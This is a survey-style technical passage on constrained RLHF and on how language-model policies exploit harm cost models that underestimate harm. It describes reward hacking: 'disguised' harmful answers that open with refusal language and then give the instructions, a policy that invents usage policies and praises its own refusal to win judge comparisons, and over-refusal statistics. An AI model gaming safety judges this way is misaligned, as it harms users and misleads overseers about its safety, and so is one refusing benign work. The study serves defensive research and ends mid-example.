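# Pessimistic and uncertainty-aware harm costs in constrained RLHF

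## Constrained RLHF and the learned harm cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Constrained RLHF maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping a separate estimate of harm below a limit. These goals conflict on some requests because the most complete answer to a dangerous question can also be the most harmful. Refusing every request would avoid harmful answers but make the model useless.

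Both scores come from learned models, which make mistakes. Mistakes in the harm estimate are especially important because that estimate alone determines whether the language model counts as safe enough during training.

### Preference data and the reward model

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response $y$. Training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. This model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

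The feedback comes in pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most RLHF work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $R$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

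$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. The reward model is a neural network that learns these scores by being trained to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores rank responses but have no natural zero, because the predictions depend only on score differences and don't change when the same constant is added to every score for a prompt.

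The reinforcement learning stage then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. If the policy could represent any distribution, the best one would reweight the reference policy, giving each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability. With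 $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a small scoring error can reshape the policy. Real training only approximates this solution, because a neural network cannot represent every distribution.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Constrained RLHF for language models began with *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), by a group at Peking University. The paper uses a framework from safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping one or more costs under set thresholds.

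Dai and colleagues first changed the annotation. In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall preference per pair of responses, so when one response is a thorough answer to a dangerous question, they have to trade usefulness against harm. Dai and colleagues instead asked for separate preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one response refuses and mentions the law while the other offers a plan. The plan is preferred for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they judged the two separately, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

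The labelling procedure comes from a sister project, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *BeaverTails*. Annotators first check a question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- unethical behaviour without violence, such as cheating
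- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A question-answer pair is unsafe if it poses a risk in any category. A pair with an alarming question can still be safe if the answer neutralizes the risk. In a second stage, the annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, they must place every safe response above every unsafe one.

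The larger BeaverTails release holds safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs, 55.36% of which are labelled unsafe, and 361,903 comparisons on each of the two criteria. Annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time, but on which of two responses was more harmful only 60.91% of the time. The "true harm" that a cost model is trained to predict therefore combines judgements that often conflict.

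*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset, sorts harm into 19 categories and grades it as minor, moderate or severe. It contains 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, along with 166,800 preference comparisons. Minor harm is brief, and people recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks a law and calls for government or professional intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair.

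### The cost model

A reward model needs only to rank. A harm limit needs something more, a point on the scale where harm begins, and the pairwise loss cannot supply one. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model $C$ on a loss with two parts. Let $s = +1$ for a response that annotators labelled harmful and $s = -1$ for a harmless one, and let $y_w$ now stand for the more harmful response of a pair:

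$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w,x)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l,x))\big]$$

The pairwise term also uses the Bradley-Terry model and trains the cost model to predict which response is more harmful. The classification term pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret this term as additional Bradley-Terry comparisons against an imaginary response that is on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under this interpretation, a cost of 3 means a 95% chance that the response is more harmful than the borderline one.

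The classification term accounts for much of the cost model's accuracy in predicting safety labels. In the conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on first-round data without this term. It predicted safety labels with 55.4% accuracy, little better than chance, and its scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. The full cost model reached 95.62% accuracy in the same round.

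Accuracy fell to 84.54% and 85.88% in the two later rounds, each with its own data and cost model. At that accuracy, the cost model gives about one test response in seven a cost with the wrong sign. Some of these are harmless responses with a positive cost, and others are harmful responses with a negative cost, whose harm the model underestimates. This gap between score and true harm is model error. Sampling more responses does not reduce it, because the cost model would score the new ones with the same fault. More samples reduce only sampling error, which comes from averaging over a finite number of responses.

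The size of a cost is also hard to interpret because the label $s$ takes only two values. A very high cost may reflect a severe harm or just an obvious one. Ji and colleagues trained with this binary label even though their dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, includes severity grades.

### From every response to the average

Ideally, no response would be harmful at all:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

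where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning has no practical way to enforce this, because the condition covers every response the policy might produce. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a condition on the average, $\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] \le -d$. The right-hand side is the cost limit, and a positive $d$ tightens it by a safety margin.

Limiting the average cost is a much weaker requirement than limiting the cost of every response. Suppose nine responses each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 15. The average is −0.3, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is seriously harmful.

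To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues used the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$, so $J_C$ is positive exactly when the policy exceeds the limit. The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy as in ordinary RLHF but with $R - \lambda C$ in place of the reward. The second step updates the multiplier:

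$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the learning rate in the later rounds, an average cost 2 above the limit raises the multiplier to about 1.08, and one 2 below lowers it to about 0.92. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. To keep training steady, Dai and colleagues also divided the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier shifts the balance towards safety without making the updates larger. They split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost so that its relative strength does not depend on $\lambda$.

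An alternative is to fix the weight in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but fell short of the adaptive multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses.

An adaptive multiplier saves developers from choosing a weight, but it doesn't check the harm estimate. Training computes $J_C$ from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. If the cost model underestimates some harm and the policy drifts towards it, $J_C$ can stay below zero, and the multiplier will then shrink while true harm rises.

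### The three-round experiment

The original experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since its models are several generations old. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples, partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts. In each of three rounds, they generated responses, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also added prompts from their own attacks on the current model. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

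Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also computed Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons of responses. With human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

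It is unclear how much of this the constraint itself achieved. Every round changed the prompts, the labels and the cost model along with the policy, and the evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect, but it rests on one small model and one automated judge. Ji and colleagues later repeated the procedure on models built from Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their Llama 3 model beat its starting point in 92.5% of harmlessness comparisons after constrained RLHF with separate labels, and in 86.8% after ordinary RLHF with a single label. On the oldest model, the figures were almost the same, at 86.5% and 86.1%.

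### Unsafe compliance, over-refusal and the operating point

A model can easily reach a low rate of harmful responses by refusing many requests, so an assessment should measure both how often it responds harmfully and how often it refuses harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both rates for 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*.

Unsafe compliance means giving a harmful answer to a request that the model should have declined or answered safely. The unsafe compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely. In one example, a user asks for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, and DeepSeek-R1-7B replies with an organized list of benefits.

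Over-refusal means refusing a benign request, often one that only sounds dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a routine programming question. The over-refusal rate here is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses.

The two rates together form a model's operating point. On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around borderline requests, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B complied unsafely with 0.30% of harmful prompts and refused 11.12% of benign ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B complied unsafely with 29.71% and refused 0.26%. Across all 21 models, however, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero. Both rates were low for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.16% and 0.80%) and high for Airavata-7B (11.70% and 40.70%). A method that allows for errors in the harm cost can therefore move a model to a better operating point, or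 only trade one failure for the other. The measurements are also uncertain, because the two language models used as judges largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on what counted as harmful compliance.

### Constrained RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Safe RLHF as a baseline and reuse its released models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), Safe RLHF won 76.5% of harmlessness comparisons against the starting model and the paper's own method won 82.1%, with nearly equal helpfulness. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Safe RLHF's seven-billion-parameter Beaver reward and cost models to train a policy with 70 million parameters.

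Much of the recent work concerns the optimization. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the policy and the multiplier can circle around the solution without settling on it. Their averages over the run may converge, but developers deploy the last model. To address this, they base each update on a prediction of the next gradient. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. Du and colleagues cut the number of models to train from three to two, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends the scheme beyond chat to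 models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions.

Other papers change the constraint. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average cost. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the harm limits, including policies used only for exploration.

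It is harder to establish whether the leading commercial developers use constrained RLHF, though they do track both error rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Its description of training mentions post-training and fine-tuning in general terms and names no algorithm.

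## How training exploits a cost model that underestimates harm

A test set measures how often a cost model errs on responses already collected, but training changes which responses the policy gives. It raises the probability of responses with a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost, including harmful ones whose cost the model underestimates. A short derivation shows how large this effect is for an idealized policy.

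### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

Hold the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ fixed and take a single prompt $x$. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of response $y$ and $\hat c(y)$ for its estimated cost. The training objective is then

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y|x)\Big[r(y) - \lambda \hat c(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

The cost limit adds only a constant, so it drops out. The candidate for the best policy is the reweighted reference policy of ordinary RLHF, with $r - \lambda\hat c$ in place of the reward:

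$$\pi^*_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y) - \lambda \hat c(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r - \lambda\hat c = \beta\log(\pi^*_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*_\lambda(\cdot|x)\big)$$

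The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*_\lambda$ is the best policy. Du and colleagues build their training method on this formula. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) arrives at the same formula from a different problem, in which a policy serves one group while guaranteeing another a minimum level of welfare.

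Suppose the cost model underestimates the harm of one response by $e$, so that $\hat c = c - e$. The response's weight, before division by $Z$, grows by a factor of $\exp(\lambda e/\beta)$. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$, an underestimate of 2 points multiplies the weight by about 7.4, and an overestimate of 2 points divides it by the same factor.

Overestimates and underestimates of harm therefore don't cancel. Suppose a large set of harmful responses all have the same reward, true cost and reference probability, and the cost model underestimates half of them by 2 points and overestimates the other half by 2. Its average error on the reference policy's harmful responses is zero. After training with $\lambda = \beta = 1$, the underestimated half receives 98% of the set's probability, and the cost model underestimates the trained policy's harmful responses by 1.9 points on average. If the errors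 instead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of reward and true cost, the average underestimate after training is $\lambda\sigma^2/\beta$, which doubles when the KL penalty $\beta$ is halved.

In practice, the errors themselves may also grow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, points out that an optimized policy can favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the learned scores are based on few or no examples. The KL penalty restrains the policy only roughly in proportion to this risk. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty is too weak for some policies and needlessly strict for others that stray far from the data and still perform well. Its experiments test the quality of summaries and film reviews and do not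 include a harm cost.

Many scoring errors do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses reward errors in policy training and finds that some are benign and a few help. An underestimated cost can be harmless because, under the formula, a response also needs some reference probability and enough reward to become likely. A harmful answer whose cost is badly underestimated will stay rare if it is incoherent.

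### A harmful request with three responses

In a simple example, a model can respond to a request for dangerous instructions in three ways. It can refuse, give a plain harmful answer, or give a disguised harmful answer that opens with refusal-like language and then provides the instructions. The cost model correctly classifies the plain answer as harmful but gives the disguised one a cost of −1, although its true cost is 4. The reference policy gives each response the same probability, and $\beta = \lambda = 1$.

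| Response | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Probability after training on true costs | Probability after training on estimated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | −3 | 96.5% | 26.8% |
| Plain harmful answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Disguised harmful answer | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1.8% | 72.7% |

The last column uses weights of $e^{3}$ for the refusal, $e^{-1}$ for the plain answer and $e^{4}$ for the disguised one. Training raises the probability of a harmful answer from 67% to about 73%. It lowers the estimated average cost from 0 to −1.5, which is below a limit of zero. But it raises the true average cost from 1.7 to 2.1, because it replaces plain harmful answers with disguised ones.

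An adaptive multiplier makes this worse. It falls until the estimated average cost reaches zero, here at a multiplier of about 0.23. The policy then gives harmful answers 94% of the time, and the true average cost is 3.6.

Raising the multiplier by hand would help here. At $\lambda = 3$ the policy refuses 95% of the time, because the cost model still assigns the refusal a lower cost than the disguised answer. But if the cost model gave both a cost of −3, the disguised answer would remain about 20 ($e^3$) times as likely as the refusal at any multiplier. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), on training agents with a learned model of their environment, describes a simple version of this problem. An unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, a safe action has zero reward and zero cost, and the cost model predicts zero cost for both because its data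 never included the unsafe event. Even when the multiplier is updated from measurements of the real cost, it grows without bound and the policy stays unsafe, because the multiplier only scales differences in estimated cost and the two estimates are equal. In Safe RLHF, where the multiplier follows the learned cost, it would not rise at all.

### Model error, sampling error and cost spread

During training, the average cost is an estimate from $n$ sampled responses. Its total error splits into two parts:

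$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat c(y_i) - \mathbb{E}[c] \;=\; \underbrace{\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat c(y_i) - \mathbb{E}[\hat c]\Big)}_{\text{sampling error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat c] - \mathbb{E}[c]\big)}_{\text{average model error}}$$

Neither term includes cost spread, which is how much the true cost varies from one response to the next. The spread can be large even when developers know the average cost exactly. The following three policies each have a cost limit of zero.

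In a case of large model error, every response might have a true cost of 2 while the cost model scores them all between −1.1 and −0.9. A developer who scores 10,000 responses would get an average of −1.0 with almost no sampling error. The scores would also have little spread, because the responses hardly differ in harm. The average would still be 3 points too low, and scoring another million responses would not correct it.

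Sampling error dominates when the cost model is accurate but the sample is tiny. Suppose the limit on average cost is zero, all costs fall between −1 and 1.4, and the policy's true average is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the developer scores only four responses, the standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{4} = 0.4$, so the estimate will fall below zero roughly three times in ten, and the policy will pass even though it slightly exceeds the limit. With 400 responses, the standard error is 0.04 and this mistake is very unlikely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this kind of error and states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

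When costs vary widely, the average can be low even though some responses are severely harmful. If an accurate cost model scores a million responses from a policy, and 99% of them cost −3 while the remaining 1% cost 20, the average of −2.77 is correct, but one response in a hundred is severely harmful.

The three uncertainties interact. A wider spread increases sampling error for any given number of responses, and a cost model may be least accurate on rare, severe responses. The uncertainties still need separate treatment, since a guarantee against one may not cover the others. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee covers the average over a fixed distribution of prompts, but not individual prompts, individual responses, or a changed distribution.

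Error in the cost model has more than one source. If the model was trained on too few labels, more labels will help. Latham and Moharrami note that if the model's form cannot express the true cost, some error may remain even with more preference data. The labels may also omit a harm altogether. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the consequences of actions, distinguishes this last problem from inaccurate prediction. A planner that meets its internal cost condition may have predicted the real cost badly, or the condition may never have covered the relevant harm.

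### Blind spots in the labels

The hardest model errors to detect are those that all of the training data share. Consider the classification term in the loss of Dai and colleagues on its own. With unlimited data, it fits the cost of a type of response to the log-odds that annotators label it harmful:

$$C = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If annotators recognize a harm but make careless mistakes 10% of the time, then $p = 0.9$ and the cost settles at 2.2. The sign is right, and extra labels make it more reliable. A weak labeler, such as a small classifier or an annotator with no training in chemistry, might recognize a technically worded synthesis route as harmful only 10% of the time. The cost then settles at −2.2, and more labels from the same source bring it closer to that value.

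The usual checks don't reveal a blind spot that comes from mistakes in the training labels. Held-out test labels contain the same mistakes, so a cost model that reproduces them perfectly gets a perfect score. Other models trained on the same labels will tend to reproduce them too, and their agreement looks like confidence. To find the blind spot, developers need judgements of the current policy's responses from a source that doesn't share it.

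It may be hard to find a second safety classifier whose errors are independent of the first's. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They treated its verdict as confident when it assigned at least 93% to one answer. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30 as safe. It never confidently flagged a safe response as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15 of the same 30 responses, when it would have missed about three if its errors had been independent of Jev's. Another classifier, WildGuard, missed 16.

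Stronger models did little better on responses from a trained policy. Human annotators judged that 10 of the responses Jev had confidently passed were harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. This is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it seems, because the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance across the audit, and they had not both labeled any of those 10 responses harmful before settling on a final label. Some of the responses that all the models missed may be cases where people also disagree about what counts as harm.

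### The missing zero point

A cost model can also rank every response correctly but be wrong about where harm begins, because pairwise labels stay the same when every cost for a prompt $x$ shifts by the same amount $b(x)$. Such shifts can change whether the average cost stays within its limit. In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from every estimated cost lowers the average from −1.5 to −3.5, and adding 2 raises it to 0.5, which breaks the limit.

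The shift changes the policy only through the multiplier $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, $b(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so the policy in the example still gives harmful answers 73% of the time after either shift. But training adjusts $\lambda$ by comparing the shifted average cost with the limit. A zero point that is too low therefore makes $\lambda$ settle at too small a value for all prompts, and one that is too high pushes the policy towards refusing. Only the average shift matters for a limit on average cost. If costs are too low on medical prompts and too high by the same amount on legal ones, with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel in the constraint, although the cost of any single response is still misleading.

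Du and colleagues describe a general formulation in which the cost model is fitted to comparisons alone and the cost limit is zero. Comparisons cannot determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Latham and Moharrami suggest either calibrating the scale separately or replacing the absolute limit with a relative one, such as requiring the average cost to be at least 2 points below that of the reference policy. With a relative limit, the unknown position of zero cancels when the two costs are compared. However, a policy that improves greatly on a very harmful reference policy can meet such a limit and still be harmful.

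The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF supply the missing information, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparisons can overwhelm them. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons and only five labels, and training the model to give one harmless response a higher cost than another may push that cost above zero. This argument counts each label once, whereas Safe RLHF's published loss includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With this weighting, a cost model that could set each response's cost separately would keep every response labelled safe below zero. Real cost models share parameters across responses and do put some safe responses above zero, in some cases because of alarming keywords, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*.

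### Evidence that policies exploit learned scores

The best-known evidence concerns helpfulness or general quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experimental design that Gao and colleagues introduced the same year. A large "gold" reward model replaces human labelers and labels the data for a smaller reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Both models' scores rise at first, but later the gold score falls while the smaller model's score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Larger reward models and more data reduce it.

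*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. The study used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as its gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, policies trained against them improved on those scores but got worse according to the gold judge. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the gold judge rated highly, but partly for the wrong reasons. One policy learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. It won around 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The two kinds of judge had differed much less in a fixed test of agreement with the gold judge, so that test was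 a poor guide to how they would perform in training. The reward was for overall quality, with harmlessness as one criterion among several.

Two papers on noisy preference labels give examples that involve harm more directly. In *CleanRM* (2026), policies trained on uncorrected labels complied with jailbreak prompts, which use tricks such as role-play to get around safety training. Their answers included steps for making cocaine. A policy trained with the paper's noise-corrected reward model refused. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) shows similar examples and attributes them to reward models that scored harmful responses highly. Both papers use a single reward model, but overestimating the reward by $\lambda e$ has the same effect on the policy as underestimating the cost by $e$. The examples show that the failure occurs, but not how often.

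*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) measured how often selection exploits errors in a learned safety filter, without any training. The procedure draws $N$ responses, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of responses is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe response, the chance of returning one of them is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. A filter with a very small average error can therefore fail almost every time when $N$ is large.

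In an experiment by Wachi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 714 harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier identified which were truly unsafe. With the Beaver reward model from Safe RLHF, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork, a newer reward model, it fell to 6.8% on the same responses and with the same filter. They traced the difference to cases where safe and unsafe responses both passed the filter, so the reward model's scores determined which was selected. The damage from underestimating harm therefore depends heavily on whether the reward model also scores the harmful answer higher.

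Training directly on a safety score can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 whenever the report's safety classifier judged an output safe, and no reward for helpfulness. In the mode without written reasoning, the safety rate measured by an independent judge rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so the model must have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts. The policy exploited the lack of a helpfulness reward rather than an underestimate of harm, since refusals really are safe.

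Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of underestimated harm in training. They trained two models of seven to eight billion parameters with Jev's score as the reward on harmful prompts. They used a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, only to measure "passed harm", meaning responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe but Jev confidently passed.

When the reward was Jev's probability that a response was safe, passed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Passed harm mostly rose as a share of the remaining harm, because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed.

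The result changed when Lee and colleagues rounded the same probabilities, so that the reward was 1 below a 50% chance of harm and 0 above it. Passed harm then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, both statistically significant. Under this reward, a response with a 49% chance of harm earns as much as a clear refusal. Attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the training would have seemed to work if judged by that benchmark alone.

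With WildGuard's probability as the reward, passed harm stayed flat when measured by Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs when measured by gpt-oss-120b. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, like the disguised answer in the example above. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

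The absolute levels are probably too high. People who checked responses from two of the runs that used Jev's probability as the reward judged only 13.3% of the suspected misses harmful. Lee and colleagues did not audit the runs with rounded or WildGuard rewards. But their setup may understate the danger for constrained RLHF, because it gave no helpfulness reward on harmful prompts. In constrained RLHF, that reward makes a disguised harmful answer more attractive than a refusal.

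## Ensembles and other estimates of the cost model's own uncertainty

Training raises the probability of harmful responses whose cost the cost model underestimates. Developers don't know in advance which responses those are, so one group of methods estimates how uncertain the cost model is about each response and raises the cost accordingly. The usual estimate comes from an ensemble of separately trained cost models. Where their scores differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. Nearly all the experiments use ensembles of reward models, and the rules need some adapting before they apply to harm.

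### Three ways to combine cost models

Suppose $m$ cost models give a response $y$ the estimated costs $\hat c_1(y), \dots, \hat c_m(y)$, with mean $\bar c(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The three usual ways to turn them into one cost are the mean, the maximum, and the mean plus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar c(y), \qquad \max_i \hat c_i(y), \qquad \bar c(y) + k\,s(y)$$

The mean reduces errors that differ between models but ignores uncertainty. The maximum underestimates harm only if every model does. The penalty's constant $k$ sets the degree of caution, and some versions use the variance $s^2$ instead of the standard deviation.

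For reward models, where a high score is good, the cautious rules are to take the minimum of the ensemble's scores or their mean minus an uncertainty penalty, while for cost models, where a high score is bad, they are to take the maximum or the mean plus the penalty. Applying the reward rules to costs unchanged would lower the estimated cost of uncertain harms.

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ also scales the penalty. With the third rule, the quantity that training maximizes, apart from the KL penalty, is

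$$r(y) - \lambda\big(\bar c(y) + k\,s(y)\big) = r(y) - \lambda\,\bar c(y) - \lambda k\,s(y)$$

The weight on disagreement is $\lambda k$, so it shrinks whenever the multiplier does. The penalty also raises the average cost that training compares with the limit, which keeps the multiplier higher. If the models disagreed equally about every response, this would be the penalty's only effect, because adding the same amount to every cost doesn't change the policy at a fixed multiplier. The penalty steers the policy away from a particular harm only if the models disagree more about that harm than about the alternatives.

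The models must also share a zero point. Suppose two cost models both score one response 3 points more harmful than another, but one gives them 0 and 3 while the other gives them 10 and 13. The maximum always comes from the higher-scoring model, so the other contributes nothing. Models trained only on comparisons can differ this way, by a different amount for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model towards the same zero. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF also help set a common zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* trains its cost model on comparisons alone, so an ensemble of such models would need the extra penalty.

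### The harmful request with five cost models

In the earlier example, a model could answer a request for dangerous instructions with a refusal, a plain harmful answer or a disguised one. The cost model gave the disguised answer a cost of −1 instead of 4, and the trained policy gave harmful answers 73% of the time.

Now suppose a developer trains five cost models. All five score the refusal at −3 and the plain answer at 4. Four of them give the disguised answer a cost of −2.25, and the fifth gives it the correct cost of 4. The mean is still −1, but the standard deviation is 2.5. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$ as before, the rules give these results:

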